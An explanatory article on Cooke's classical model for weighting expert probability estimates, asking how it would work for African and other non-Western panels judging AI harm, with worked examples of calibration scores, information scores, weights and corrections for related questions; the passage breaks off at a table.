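# Cooke's classical model and estimates of AI harm from African and other non-Western expert panels

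## The problem: weighting experts on AI harm when few questions have known answers

Expert elicitation is a formal way of asking experts to put probabilities on an unknown quantity. Scientists and regulators use it when a decision depends on a number that neither data nor models supply, such as how toxic a new chemical is to people. Roger Cooke and colleagues at Delft University of Technology developed the classical model in the 1980s to combine the experts' answers. The analyst tests each expert on questions whose answers the analyst knows, or will soon know, but the expert does not. The analyst then gives more weight in the final estimate to experts who do well.

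Analysts have applied the method to volcanoes, nuclear accidents, public health, ecology and aviation, but no published study of harm from artificial intelligence appears to have used it. It is therefore unknown whether the method would work for African and other non-Western panels estimating such harm, and nearly all the relevant evidence comes from other fields.

### Why estimates of AI harm rest on judgement

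*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) draws on a workshop of 22 specialists to describe the evidence available to risk modellers. Benchmarks, the standard tests of what an AI system can do, show whether a capability exists but give little indication of how often people will use it to do damage. Incidents are reported selectively, the reports often omit which tool was involved, and it is hard to tell how much the AI contributed. Modellers rely on experts to fill these gaps, and the paper treats this reliance as partly a way to compensate for weak evaluations.

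Modellers also cannot easily check the result. An insurer can compare a flood model with flood records, but the catastrophes that AI risk models describe have not happened. Jackson and colleagues were concerned with AI-enabled cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control over AI systems, and they excluded job losses and algorithmic bias. Their argument is weaker for harms already under way, such as wrongful refusals of credit, because somebody could in principle count them.

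In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a panel of 272 experts estimated that, if current trends continue, 18 of 24 kinds of risk each have at least a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm within five years. Anyone who plans to act on these estimates would want to know how well the experts judge probabilities.

### Percentiles, scores and weights

In the classical model, experts give three numbers for each question. A commuter estimating the length of tomorrow's bus ride, for example, might think it is as likely to take more than 40 minutes as less, so 40 is the 50th percentile, or median. The commuter might also see a one-in-twenty chance that the ride takes under 30 minutes and the same chance that it takes over 75. Those are the 5th and 95th percentiles, and the range between them should contain the true time on nine days out of ten. A single estimate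 of 40 minutes would not show how much longer than usual the ride could take.

One bus ride can't show whether a commuter judges journey times well, but ten rides begin to. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert Elicitation*, consider an expert who gives 90 per cent ranges for ten quantities and so should expect about one true value to fall outside its range. If the expert's probabilities are right, three or more misses will occur by chance about 7 per cent of the time, four or more about 1 per cent, and five or more about 0.2 per cent. The model uses this reasoning to give each expert a score from 0 to 1, called statistical accuracy. It also rewards narrow ranges, because a commuter who allows for anything between one minute and ten hours will hardly ever miss but will provide no useful information.

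Overconfidence means giving ranges too narrow to contain the truth as often as claimed. Experts with excellent credentials often score poorly on statistical accuracy. In 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015, Colson and Cooke counted 87 experts with a score above 0.05, the customary threshold in statistical testing, and 233 below it. About a third scored below 0.0001. Overconfidence may not explain all of these low scores, because medians that are consistently too high or too low also reduce the score.

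Colson and Cooke describe a study of invasive species in the North American Great Lakes that illustrates what the scores do in practice. Nine experts answered 13 calibration questions, which were used to score them, on topics such as the weight of fish that commercial boats landed in 2006. They also answered 41 target questions, which the study was meant to answer. Some of these were about what the same figures would have been if ships had never carried foreign species into the lakes, which nobody will ever observe.

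The analysts then pooled the nine sets of answers in two ways. Equal weighting averages the experts' distributions. Performance weighting bases each expert's weight on their scores and usually leaves out anyone below a cut-off. The experts' statistical accuracy ranged from 0.45 down to about one in a billion, and only two of the nine received any performance weight. The performance-weighted pool scored 0.928 and the equally weighted pool 0.044. The two pools gave similar median estimates of the damage, but the 90 per cent ranges under equal weights were on average 34 per cent wider. The comparison slightly favoured performance weighting, because the analysts used the same questions to set the weights and to test them.

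Seven of the nine experts thus had no influence on the final figures. That is defensible if the 13 questions were a fair test. But if an analyst convenes a panel to include views from several African countries and then scores it on badly chosen questions, the same method can exclude most of those views for no good reason.

### Where the model came from

The method was developed in safety engineering. French (2021), in *The Classical Model*, traces it to a project the Dutch government funded between 1985 and 1989. In an interview with Nane and Hanea (2021), in *Building on Foundations*, Cooke credits his colleague Christian Preyssl with starting the applications at ESTEC, the European Space Agency's technical centre. Early studies for the agency dealt with space debris and the safety of composite materials. Cooke set out the theory in his 1991 book, *Experts in Uncertainty*, and has hardly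 changed the model since, which helped a large body of comparable studies accumulate.

### Which questions make a fair test

Cooke and Goossens (1999), in *Procedures Guide for Structured Expert Judgment*, a manual written for the European Commission, sort calibration questions by timing and by subject. A prediction concerns a value that does not exist when the expert answers, such as next month's rainfall in Kumasi. A retrodiction concerns a value that already exists but that the expert does not know, such as the result of an unpublished survey. By subject, a "domain" question falls squarely within the expert's field. An "adjacent" question comes from a neighbouring field where the expert can still make an educated guess. The manual offers a crude ranking, with more plus signs for more meaningful questions:

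| | Prediction | Retrodiction |
|---|---|---|
| Domain | +++ | ++ |
| Adjacent | ++ | + |

Hanea and Nane (2021), in *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model*, call adjacent retrodictions a "last resort". They also define predictions more loosely. In their example, experts are asked in November 2019 about the share of unvaccinated children in Europe from 2015 to 2018, and the only source is a World Health Organization report due that December. Strictly speaking, this is a retrodiction, because those years have already passed. The looser definition is more useful for a panel on AI harm, because figures awaiting publication are easier to find than events that will resolve within a few weeks, and the test works as long as no expert can look up the answer. Colson warns against anything "google-able" for the same reason in the training slides *Classical model*.

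Cooke requires that the calibration questions draw on the experts' own expertise, which rules out general-knowledge questions such as asking a toxicologist for the population of Venice. The manual's main support for this rule is an experiment that compared teachers at a technical training institution with their students. The teachers did significantly better on technical questions, both in statistical accuracy and in the narrowness of their ranges, but the two groups did not differ significantly on general knowledge. Knowing a subject seems to include knowing how unsure to be about it, and general-knowledge questions do not measure that. Colson and Cooke add the practical point that reviewers in the field will reject the weights if they do not accept the calibration questions as a sign of ability on the target questions.

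The case for adjacent questions is weaker. It assumes that people who do well on them will also do well on the target questions, and Cooke and Goossens conceded in 1999 that there was "no direct proof" of this. Their evidence was indirect, in that more experienced people did better on adjacent retrodictions, though not on general knowledge. More than two decades later, Hanea and Nane wrote that it was still unknown how well experts extrapolate to adjacent fields.

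Critics raise this objection to calibration questions of every kind, and Cooke has a standard reply, which he repeated to Nane and Hanea. He asks whether you would give equal weight, on the questions that matter, to an expert who was accurate and informative on the calibration questions and one who was wildly overconfident. Most people would not. This reply is persuasive when the calibration questions come from the same field as the questions that matter, but less so the further apart the subjects are. It assumes that someone who is overconfident on one subject will be overconfident on others, whereas the experiment with the teachers suggests that good judgement of uncertainty depends at least partly on the subject.

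### Why AI harm offers so few of them

Cooke and Goossens ask for at least ten calibration questions in each sub-field a panel covers. This is hard to meet for AI harm, for several reasons.

The harms are new, and Hanea and Nane describe a similar difficulty with a parasite that had begun to infect a species of oyster it was not previously known to infect. There were no data on the pair, so analysts asked about the same parasite in a different oyster and about a related parasite in the same oyster. An analyst interested in voice-cloning fraud in Kenya could likewise ask adjacent questions, either about older kinds of telephone fraud in Kenya or about voice-cloning fraud in a country that has counted it. A change of place is enough to make a question adjacent. In another of Hanea and Nane's examples, the calibration questions concern *Salmonella* cases in Dutch provinces and the target is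 the number of cases in the whole European Union, so the context differs even though the bacterium is the same. By that standard, questions based on American data on AI incidents are at best adjacent for a panel judging harm in Ghana.

Many of the harms also lack an agreed measure. The manual limits analysts to questions about quantities that someone could observe, at least in principle. They could not ask about "damage to public trust", but they could ask, "Of 1,000 loan applications that an automated system refused in Nairobi last year, how many would a human reviewer have approved?" Somebody would have to carry out that review before analysts could use the answer to score experts. Existing figures may also disagree. Participants in a workshop held by Jackson and colleagues noted that estimates of damage differed widely between sources.

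Records of AI harm are probably even sparser outside North America and Europe, although this is an inference, not a measured result. Incident collections depend on someone noticing a harm, publishing an account of it and connecting it to an AI system. Each step is less likely where fewer newspapers, courts and regulators look for such cases, and compilers are less likely to find accounts published in languages they do not read.

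Calibration questions are also harder to prepare when the research community is small. Hanea and Nane recommend consulting a couple of specialists when drafting the questions, but those specialists can then no longer serve on the panel. In a country with a dozen people who know both AI and, say, agricultural credit, this noticeably shrinks the pool of possible panelists. Cooke and Goossens also observe that members of a small field tend to know about one another's current experiments, so panelists may already know the unpublished results an analyst wants to test them on.

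### Feasibility, validity and transfer

Three questions about using the classical model with panels of this kind are easily confused. The practical one is whether an analyst can recruit the experts, train them to think in percentiles, find enough calibration questions and get complete answers. One finished study is enough to show that this can be done in its setting.

To show that the weights are valid for a panel's field and region, analysts need evidence that experts who score well on some questions from that field and region also do well on others held back from the scoring, or on the target questions once the answers are known. A study in Lagos could run smoothly and produce weights without providing any evidence that they beat a simple average.

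Transfer is the degree to which performance on questions from one field or region predicts performance in another. Weights based on good Nigerian road data might be valid for estimating Nigerian road deaths but worthless for estimating losses from AI-enabled fraud. Transfer between regions may also differ from transfer between fields. Someone who judges uncertainty well about online fraud in Britain might also do so about online fraud in Nigeria, but do badly on crop yields in either country. Weighting experts on AI harm depends mostly on transfer, because few questions about that harm in the relevant region have known answers.

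"Non-Western" is a loose label. It covers a machine-learning laboratory in Beijing, a public health institute in Dhaka and a small policy group in Lusaka, which may have little in common in their training, data or habits of stating uncertainty. A result from one is weak evidence about the others. The label also doesn't distinguish between where experts live, where they trained and which region they are judging. An epidemiologist from Accra may have trained in London, work in Geneva and give estimates for Ghana, and a low score on Ghanaian questions would not by itself show which of these factors, if any, mattered.

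Cooke and Goossens report a study of Dutch project managers who assessed the prospects of project proposals. The younger managers were better judges of probability, but they also handled proportionally more projects in the Netherlands, which were more predictable than projects abroad. This difference may explain their advantage. The same problem could affect a panel of African and European experts if each group answers calibration questions about its own region, since a lower score for one group might only mean that its region is harder to predict.

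## How the classical model turns answers into weights

The arithmetic behind the weights is short. An example with three invented experts, A, B and C, who have each answered the same ten questions, shows how a few misses can decide who has influence on a panel.

### Statistical accuracy

An expert's 5th, 50th and 95th percentiles divide the possible answers to a question into four bins. The expert thus gives the true answer a 5 per cent chance of falling in the lowest bin, 45 per cent in each of the two middle bins, and 5 per cent in the highest. These are the stated probabilities, p = (0.05, 0.45, 0.45, 0.05).

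The analyst counts how many of the N true answers fell in each bin and divides by N, which gives four observed frequencies, s. A single number then measures the gap between s and p:

T = 2N × [s₁ ln(s₁/p₁) + s₂ ln(s₂/p₂) + s₃ ln(s₃/p₃) + s₄ ln(s₄/p₄)]

Here ln is the natural logarithm, and an empty bin adds nothing to the sum. The sum in brackets, which statisticians call relative information or Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when s equals p and grows as the two differ more. Multiplying by 2N makes the result larger when the same mismatch holds over more questions.

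If the expert's probabilities are right and the questions are independent, T roughly follows a chi-square distribution with 3 degrees of freedom, a standard curve that describes how large such gaps get by luck. The expert's statistical accuracy is the probability that a value drawn from this curve is at least as large as their T. Scores range from 0 to 1, and the lower the score, the harder it is to explain the gap by luck.

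For expert A, five true answers fell in each of the two middle bins and none fell in the outer bins. Each middle bin contributes 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.45), or about 0.053, so the bracketed sum is 0.105 and T is 2.11. The chance of a larger T is 0.55.

| Expert | True answers in each bin | T | Statistical accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 2.11 | 0.55 |
| B | 2, 3, 3, 2 | 6.22 | 0.10 |
| C | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 15.01 | 0.0018 |

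B's ranges missed four true answers and C's missed six, when each expert should have expected about one miss. The two extra misses make C's score less than a fiftieth of B's. Hanea and Nane put the score for C's pattern at "order 10⁻²", but their formula gives 0.0018.

A had no misses, which is slightly too few for the best possible score. The best possible result on ten questions is (1, 4, 4, 1), which scores 0.83. Differences among high scores mean little, however. Hanea and Nane found by simulation that the chi-square curve fits poorly at ten questions, and they advise reading the score as a rough indication of whether an expert is well calibrated.

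The score depends only on which bin the truth fell into, so a near miss counts the same as a wild one. An expert whose medians are consistently too low can score badly even if every true value falls within the stated ranges. Bin counts of (0, 0, 10, 0), for example, score about 0.001. *TU Delft expert judgment data base* (Cooke and Goossens, 2008) describes a similar case in a study of office rents in Dutch cities. The equally weighted pool scored only 0.056, mainly because 4 of the 16 true rents lay above its medians. Yet its medians were, on the whole, slightly closer to the true rents than those of the performance-weighted pool.

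Hanea and Nane give an even odder example. Two experts state the same ranges, but one of them gets four medians exactly right. The model puts an exact hit in the bin below the median, so that expert has bin counts of (1, 6, 2, 1) and a score of 0.39, while the other expert scores 0.83.

Other measures of accuracy avoid some of these quirks but have their own. In *Scoring rules and performance, new analysis of expert judgment data*, Nane and Cooke (2024) adapted the continuous ranked probability score, which weather forecasters use, so that it works across different units and doesn't depend on the chi-square approximation. But their version can't detect medians that are consistently too high or too low.

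### Information

The information score measures how far an expert has committed to particular values. For each question the analyst finds the lowest and highest values that any expert gave as a percentile, includes the true answer if it is known, and extends this interval by 10 per cent at each end. The result is the intrinsic range. The analyst then spreads each bin's probability evenly across the bin and compares the resulting distribution with a flat one over the whole range. If r is the share of the range that a bin occupies, the score for one question is

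I = 0.05 ln(0.05/r₁) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₂) + 0.45 ln(0.45/r₃) + 0.05 ln(0.05/r₄)

and the expert's information score is the average over the questions.

If the range runs from 0 to 100, percentiles of 30, 50 and 70 score 0.55, and percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 score about 1.15. Halving the distance between the outer percentiles roughly doubles the score, which agrees with the rule of thumb in *Classical Model Performance Measures and Combination*, a technical appendix to a journal article on the method. But Hanea and Nane point out that percentiles of 15, 17 and 75 also score 1.15, although the outer two are three times as far apart, because the expert has put 45 per cent of the probability between 15 and 17.

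This score barely depends on the true answer, so any expert can raise it by giving percentiles that are closer together. One member with extreme percentiles also widens the intrinsic range and raises everyone else's score, which is why Cooke and Goossens say that information scores cannot be compared between studies.

When the answers to a question span more than about four orders of magnitude, analysts usually measure the range on a logarithmic scale. Estimates of financial losses from AI-enabled fraud could easily spread that far. Hanea and Nane say there is no theory behind the choice of scale, so an analyst should check whether a linear scale would change the weights.

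### From scores to weights

An expert's combined score is their statistical accuracy multiplied by their information score, or zero if their accuracy falls below a cut-off, α. Each expert's weight is their share of the panel's total combined score. The example below uses invented information scores and a cut-off low enough to keep all three experts in.

| Expert | Statistical accuracy | Information | Combined score | Weight |
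|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.550 | 1.0 | 0.550 | 76.8% |
| B | 0.101 | 1.6 | 0.162 | 22.6% |
| C | 0.0018 | 2.4 | 0.0043 | 0.6% |

C is by far the most informative of the three but has almost no influence. C would need an information score of about 305 to match A's weight. Among 322 experts in studies before 2006, Hanea and Nane found information scores between 0.25 and 3.81, so the highest was about 15 times the lowest. Statistical accuracy varies far more. The appendix reports that the best and worst experts in a single study generally differ by a factor of 10,000 or more.

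Cooke and Goossens intended this imbalance. They call accuracy a "fast" function and information a "slow" one, and they want information to separate only experts who are about equally accurate. Otherwise experts could gain influence by being overconfident. As a result, one expert can easily receive all the weight, which happened in 15 of the 45 studies they reviewed.

The cut-off, α, contributes to this. The analyst chooses it by trying each expert's accuracy score in turn, which in the example produces three candidate pools: all three experts, A and B, or A alone. The analyst works out what each pool would have answered on the calibration questions, scores each pool as if it were another expert, and keeps the one with the highest combined score. Dropping C raises A's weight only from 76.8 to 77.3 per cent, while dropping B as well raises it to 100 per cent. The bin counts alone aren't enough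 to determine which pool would score highest, because that depends on the percentiles the experts gave.

An analyst could instead search for whatever weights make the pool score best. Cooke and Goossens tried this on real data and found that the weights no longer reflected how well each expert had done. They therefore allow the analyst to drop experts only from the bottom of the accuracy ranking. In the study of office rents, the most accurate expert received all the weight. Pooling that expert with the third most accurate would have scored better, but the rule does not permit skipping the second.

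The theory behind the model requires a cut-off above zero but doesn't specify its value. Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, credits Simon French with the idea of optimising it, and adds that the volcanologist Willy Aspinall prefers to set it low enough for every expert to keep some weight. Cooke considers this "not really consistent with the scoring rule philosophy" but concedes that it has worked well in practice. Aspinall's approach may appeal to anyone who has recruited a panel to cover several countries, but a positive weight can still be negligible. A country whose only panelist was C, for example, would have just 0.6 per cent of the total weight.

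Experts with no weight keep a little influence, because their percentiles help set the intrinsic range. Hanea and Nane describe a study of melting ice sheets in which only two experts received weight. When the analysts removed one of the unweighted experts from the panel, the pool's accuracy fell from 0.7 to 0.3. Hanea and Nane conclude that "weight zero does not mean value zero". This is true of the ranges, but unweighted experts do not affect which values within those ranges the pool treats as likely.

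### The pooled distribution

The pooled distribution is the weighted average of the experts' distributions. For any value x, the analyst multiplies each expert's probability that the answer is x or less by that expert's weight, then adds the results.

Suppose the target question is the earlier one about how many of 1,000 refused loan applications in Nairobi a human reviewer would have approved. The experts' answers are again invented.

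| | 5th percentile | Median | 95th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 60 | 140 |
| B | 50 | 80 | 110 |
| C | 150 | 160 | 170 |
| Performance-weighted pool | 21 | 69 | 141 |
| Equally weighted pool | 26 | 97 | 168 |

The performance-weighted pool gives about a 4 per cent chance that the true figure is above 150, compared with 34 per cent in the equally weighted pool. Whether losing C's view improves the estimate depends on whether the ten questions were a fair test of judgement about Kenyan lending.

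The weights so far are global weights, which stay the same for every question. Analysts can also use item weights, which use each expert's information score on the question instead of their average score. On the loan question, A's percentiles are widely spread, so A's information score is only 0.22, compared with 0.71 for B and 1.72 for C. A's weight therefore falls to 62 per cent, while B's rises to 37 per cent and C's to 1.6 per cent. Item weights let experts reduce their own influence on questions they know less about, which would suit a panel whose members each know different countries. They work only if experts do give wider ranges on those questions. Cooke and Goossens report anecdotal evidence that item weights perform better as experts get more training in probability.

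### Does the score reward honesty?

An expert who knows how the scoring works might state percentiles that earn more weight instead of the ones they believe. In *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, Gneiting and Raftery (2005) call a scoring rule proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating their real beliefs, and strictly proper if no other statement does as well.

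The classical model has this property only in the long run. Nane and Cooke describe the combined score as asymptotically strictly proper for average probabilities. Over a very large number of questions, experts maximise their expected weight by choosing percentiles that match, on average, how often they believe the truth will fall in each of the four bins. To have this property, the model also needs a cut-off, because narrowing the gaps between percentiles can raise the information score without limit, which might eventually make up for poor accuracy. With a cut-off, an expert who misstates their beliefs over enough questions drops below it and gets no weight.

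An expert can look well calibrated on average without being 90 per cent sure of any single range. For example, they might feel certain about half of their ranges and only 80 per cent sure of the rest, which averages 90 per cent.

Clemen (2008) asked in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* whether the weighting gives experts an incentive to report honestly on each question. Calleo (2026) counts Clemen, in *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model*, among the critics who object that the accuracy score is not a proper scoring rule. The objection is correct for single answers and for the numbers of questions that real studies use.

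In practice, experts seem to gain little by reporting narrower ranges than they believe. Suppose an expert with bell-shaped beliefs has honest percentiles of 40, 50 and 60 on each of ten questions, on a scale from 0 to 100. Reporting 41, 50 and 59 instead lowers the expected accuracy score by about 5 per cent and raises the information score by about 8 per cent, so the expected combined score rises by roughly 2 per cent. With a hundred questions, the same change would lower the expected combined score. Most experts are already overconfident, and narrowing their ranges further would probably lower their scores even with ten questions.

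Cooke replied to Clemen that rewarding honest answers one at a time is a different goal from finding accurate and informative experts. Nane and Cooke give a version of the example he used. Two forecasters each state the chance of rain on 1,000 days, and both use each of ten probabilities, from 5 to 95 per cent, 100 times. For the first forecaster, it rains on exactly the stated share of days. For the second, it rains on 1 day in 100 whenever the forecast is below 50 per cent, and on 99 in 100 whenever it is above. On the Brier score, a standard proper scoring rule where lower is better, the first forecaster gets 0.34 and the second 0.18, so the badly calibrated forecaster scores better.

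The example shows that the two goals differ, but it does not show that the Brier score favors the wrong forecaster. The second forecaster separates wet days from dry ones almost perfectly, and anyone who noticed the pattern would find those forecasts far more useful. The classical model is built for users who will use the stated probabilities without adjusting them, as people who commission risk estimates usually do.

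### Quantities and one-off events

So far every answer has been a number on a scale. Many questions about AI harm instead ask whether something will happen at all. For example, the survey of 272 experts asked about catastrophic harm within five years. Experts can't give a 5th percentile for such an outcome because it either happens or doesn't.

Asking for percentiles of the probability itself does not solve this. It breaks the rule in the 1999 manual by Cooke and Goossens that questions must concern something observable. Nobody can observe the probability of a single event, so there would be no true value to score the expert against.

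An analyst also cannot safely score experts on percentiles and then apply the weights to their probabilities of events. Hanea and Nane argue that calibration questions should take the same form as the target questions, because there is no reason to assume that skill at one task carries over to another. They cite a couple of studies in which experts who did better at giving percentiles for single quantities tended to do worse at judging how those quantities depend on each other. Judging dependence is not the same as judging the probability of events, but the finding is a reason for caution about applying weights from one task to another.

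One remedy is to ask for a quantity instead. For example, an analyst could ask how many videos fact-checkers will judge to be AI-generated in the month before Ghana's next election, rather than whether such videos will disrupt it. Experts can give percentiles for this count, and someone can check it later. But the count doesn't measure disruption, because hundreds of fake videos could have no effect on the result and a single one could matter.

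Counts fail in another way for rare harms. Hanea and Nane describe an expert who expects one of ten coral reefs to become diseased. The only count below one is zero, so the expert has to give zero as the 5th percentile, which formally leaves a 5 per cent chance of a negative number of diseased reefs. The problem is worse for catastrophes, because the percentiles cannot show the most important disagreement, which is over how likely the event is. An expert who thinks there is a 4 per cent chance of one event and no chance of a second would give 0, 0 and 0 as the three percentiles, and so would an expert who puts the chance of an event at one in a million.

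Analysts sometimes adjust such answers slightly to make them usable, for instance by raising a 5th percentile of 0 per cent by 0.00000001. The adjustment means nothing to the expert, but it can change the weights. On a scale fixed at 0 to 100, the lowest bin then adds about 1.0 to the information score for that question, whereas with a 5th percentile of 1 per cent it would have added 0.08.

Analysts can also break the event into quantities that experts can judge. For AI-enabled fraud, these might be the number of attempts, the share that succeed and the loss from each success. In the procedure described in the 1999 manual, analysts draw a value for each quantity from the experts' distributions, run a model with those values, and repeat this many times until the results form a distribution. The share of runs in which losses pass some threshold is an estimate of the event's probability. This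 is probably the most practical approach for harms that already happen on a small scale. For an unprecedented harm, most of the uncertainty may be about whether the model is right, and asking experts about its inputs cannot test that.

The alternative is to keep the probabilities and score them directly. Hanea and Nane (2019), in *Calibrating experts’ probabilistic assessments for improved probabilistic predictions*, set out Cooke's method for doing so. Experts sort events into ten bins, from 0–10 per cent up to 90–100 per cent. The analyst compares the share of events that occurred in each bin with the bin's midpoint, using the same measure of divergence as before, and adds up the results:

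T = Σ 2nᵢ × [sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ) + (1 − sᵢ) ln((1 − sᵢ)/(1 − pᵢ))]

Here nᵢ is the number of events in bin i, sᵢ is the share of them that occurred, and pᵢ is the bin's midpoint. The accuracy score is again the probability of getting a larger value by chance, now calculated from a chi-square distribution with 10 degrees of freedom.

This method needs far more questions. Hanea and Nane quote a rule of thumb that every bin needs at least four expected occurrences and four expected non-occurrences. The bin centred on 5 per cent then needs 80 events, and all ten bins together need at least 288. By the same rule, a bin for risks of 1 per cent would need 400 resolved events, and one for risks of one in a thousand would need 4,000. Hanea and Nane knew of only a couple of real applications of the method to questions of this type.

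A proposed alternative score works with fewer questions because its exact distribution is known. It compares the number of events that occurred with the number the expert's probabilities imply, but its formula ignores which events occurred. An expert who gave 5 per cent to ten events that all happened, and 95 per cent to ten that did not, would get a perfect score, because those probabilities imply ten occurrences and ten occurred. The score could help check whether an expert is generally too alarmed or too relaxed about AI, but it is a poor basis for weights.

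An analyst could still score the panel on a few hundred smaller events that resolve quickly, such as whether a given regulator will open a case about an AI system this quarter. Most would need to be fairly likely, or too few would happen to learn from. But an expert who does well on events with a 30 per cent chance has shown little evidence that they can tell a 1 per cent risk from a 0.1 per cent one.

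## How many calibration questions are enough, and what happens when they are alike

Scoring experts on percentiles takes far fewer questions than scoring them on the probabilities of events, but ten questions still give only a rough idea of how good an expert is. In the earlier example, expert B missed four of ten true answers and still scored 0.10, above the 0.05 threshold. If B kept missing at the same rate, the score would be 0.006 over twenty questions and 0.0003 over thirty. The score falls, even though B's judgement is the same, because luck becomes a less believable explanation for the misses as the number of questions grows.

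### How little ten questions reveal

*Validating Expert Judgment with the Classical Model* (Cooke, 2013) calculates how often a bad expert scores well by luck. Its example is an expert whose 90 per cent ranges capture only 60 per cent of the true values, which Cooke calls severe overconfidence. On ten independent questions, this expert scores below 0.05 only 54 per cent of the time, and on five questions only 36 per cent. The expert's average score does not fall below 0.05 until there are 17 questions. On ten questions, the expert has a 14 per cent chance of outscoring a colleague whose probabilities are exactly right. The more overconfident experts a panel has, the more likely it is that one of them will get the top score by luck.

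By Cooke's rules of thumb, 20 calibration questions are enough to expose severe overconfidence. Ten are enough only if the expert's estimates are also badly off in one direction, as in his example, where half of the true values lie below the expert's 5th percentile. Milder faults are much harder to detect. Even 50 questions are not enough to distinguish an expert whose 90 per cent ranges capture 80 per cent of the true values from one whose ranges capture the full 90 per cent, and the longest list in any study Cooke knew of had 55.

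Weights based on short lists of calibration questions are also unstable. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) notes that removing one question can change an expert's statistical accuracy by a factor of three or more. In his 2008 reply to Clemen, Cooke reported that the pooled distribution's score often changes by a factor of two or three when analysts drop one question out of ten.

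Even with a long list of calibration questions, experts' weights can depend heavily on a single question. One study of atmospheric dispersion, for the European Union and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, had eight experts and 23 questions. With all 23, one expert received 77 per cent of the weight and another the remaining 23 per cent. When Cooke removed the questions one at a time, the first expert's weight ranged from 41 to 100 per cent and the second's from 0 to 59 per cent.

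### Minimums and the critics' figures

Cooke and Goossens recommended at least ten calibration questions, and ten has become the usual number. Of the 33 studies that Colson and Cooke analysed, 17 used exactly ten questions, four used fewer, and the longest list had 17. Ten is a convention, and nobody has shown that it is enough. In 2014, after the model had been in use for more than twenty years, Eggstaff, Mazzuchi and Sarkani wrote in *The effect of the number of seed variables* that the question of how many calibration questions it needs "remains unanswered".

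Analysts who want to test their weights need even more questions, because they have to hold some back for the test. Cooke recommends holding back at least eight and preferably nine. A study with ten questions would then have only one or two left to set the weights.

Williams, Wilson and Wilson (2020), in *A Comparison of Prior Elicitation Aggregation using the Classical Method and SHELF*, report that Clemen thought the classical model probably needs more than ten calibration questions to perform well. They also report that Bolger and Rowe (2015) argued, in *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, that ten questions cannot show whether an expert is calibrated, and that detecting a difference of 0.1 between calibrations would take 1,546 judgements.

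Cooke answers that the studies are meant to find large differences between experts and are fit for that purpose. The number of questions needed does depend heavily on how poorly calibrated a bad expert is. Suppose an analyst simply counts how many true values fall outside an expert's 90 per cent ranges, and wants an 80 per cent chance of catching a bad expert with a 5 per cent risk of rejecting a good one. A standard calculation gives about 13 questions if the bad expert's ranges contain 60 per cent of the true values, but about 70 if they contain 80 per cent.

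In the 33 studies, the best expert's accuracy score was typically about 890,000 times the worst expert's, far more than removing a question or two could explain. Ten questions can therefore identify the worst experts on a panel. They are much less reliable for ranking the reasonably good ones, and that ranking matters because the model often gives one or two people nearly all the weight.

The dispute continued in the same journal. Cooke (2015), in a reply also titled *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, objected that Bolger and Rowe had ignored extensive public data on how experts perform. Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, answered that only experiments could settle whether unequal weights are useful. Morgan (2015), in *Our Knowledge of the World is Often Not Simple*, shared some of their doubts about calibration questions but rejected their view that policymakers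 need a single pooled distribution.

### Why similar questions make good experts look bad

All these figures depend on the questions being independent, meaning that a surprise on one doesn't change the chance of a surprise on another. Calibration questions often aren't independent, because the easiest way to add more is to ask about the same indicator in another country or year.

Suppose an analyst asks how many cases of mobile-money fraud the authorities in each of ten African countries recorded last year. An expert gives percentiles that are right for each country taken alone, but a new scam had spread across the continent and pushed up every count. Seven true values land between the expert's median and 95th percentile, and three land above the 95th. The expert's calibration score is only 0.0007 because the model treats the ten results as independent, even though the same scam affected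 them all.

Calibration concerns each question separately, but the chi-square curve behind the accuracy score also assumes that an expert's surprises are unrelated. True answers that tend to move together can make the surprises positively related. Experts who state the right probability for every question then score below 0.05 more than 5 per cent of the time, at least on lists long enough for the chi-square curve to fit. Calleo worked out how large this effect is and how to correct for it.

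The effect is worse for experts who know less, even if they give suitably wide ranges. An expert with inside knowledge of fraud in each country has already allowed for some of what the countries have in common, so their remaining errors are less closely related. An expert with only general knowledge has allowed for none of it, so their errors are more closely related. On a panel from countries with very different access to data, this could lower the scores of people whose only disadvantage is having less information.

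### The effective number of questions

The correction uses the design effect, a term Calleo takes from survey statistics. It is the factor by which the relatedness of the questions increases the chance variation in an expert's bin counts. Dividing the number of questions by the design effect gives the effective number of questions. Twenty questions with a design effect of 2 carry about as much information as ten independent ones.

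The design effect depends on how strongly the surprises on each pair of questions are correlated. A correlation of 0 means that they are unrelated, and a correlation of 1 means that they always match. If every pair has the same correlation, ρ, and there are N questions in the usual format of three percentiles, Calleo's formula becomes

design effect = 1 + (N − 1) × (0.271ρ + 0.213ρ² + 0.150ρ³ + …)

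The coefficients of the infinite series in the second bracket add up to 1, so as ρ approaches 1, the design effect approaches N and the effective number of questions approaches one, as it should if every question is the same. At lower correlations, sorting the answers into four bins hides some of the dependence.

Under this formula, if every pair of questions has at least some minimum correlation, the effective number of questions stays below 3.684 divided by that minimum. (3.684 is 1 divided by the unrounded first coefficient, about 0.271.) With a minimum correlation of 0.25, the ceiling is about 15, however many questions the analyst adds. This ceiling ignores the formula's later terms. When they are included and every pair correlates at exactly 0.25, the limit falls to about 12.

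To correct a score, the analyst divides T, the measure of mismatch from which the model calculates accuracy, by the design effect and then uses the same chi-square curve as before. Software for the classical model already has a setting that does this, called calibration power, but users had no statistical basis for choosing its value. Calleo shows that it should equal 1 divided by the design effect. More elaborate corrections simulate related questions directly and work better when there are few questions.

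The correction can change weights considerably. For the three invented experts in the earlier example, a design effect of 2 would raise A's accuracy from 0.55 to 0.79 and C's from 0.0018 to 0.057. If their information scores stayed the same and the cut-off still admitted all three, A's weight would fall from 77 to 52 per cent, while C's would rise from 0.6 to 9 per cent.

### Simulations and reanalyses

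Calleo tested the scores on simulated panels of six experts who all stated correct probabilities. The questions were points scattered over a square map, and the closer two points were, the more strongly their surprises were correlated. The table gives the percentage of these experts who scored below 0.05 without any correction. If the test were valid, about 5 per cent would score that low.

| Number of questions | Independent | Moderately related | Strongly related |
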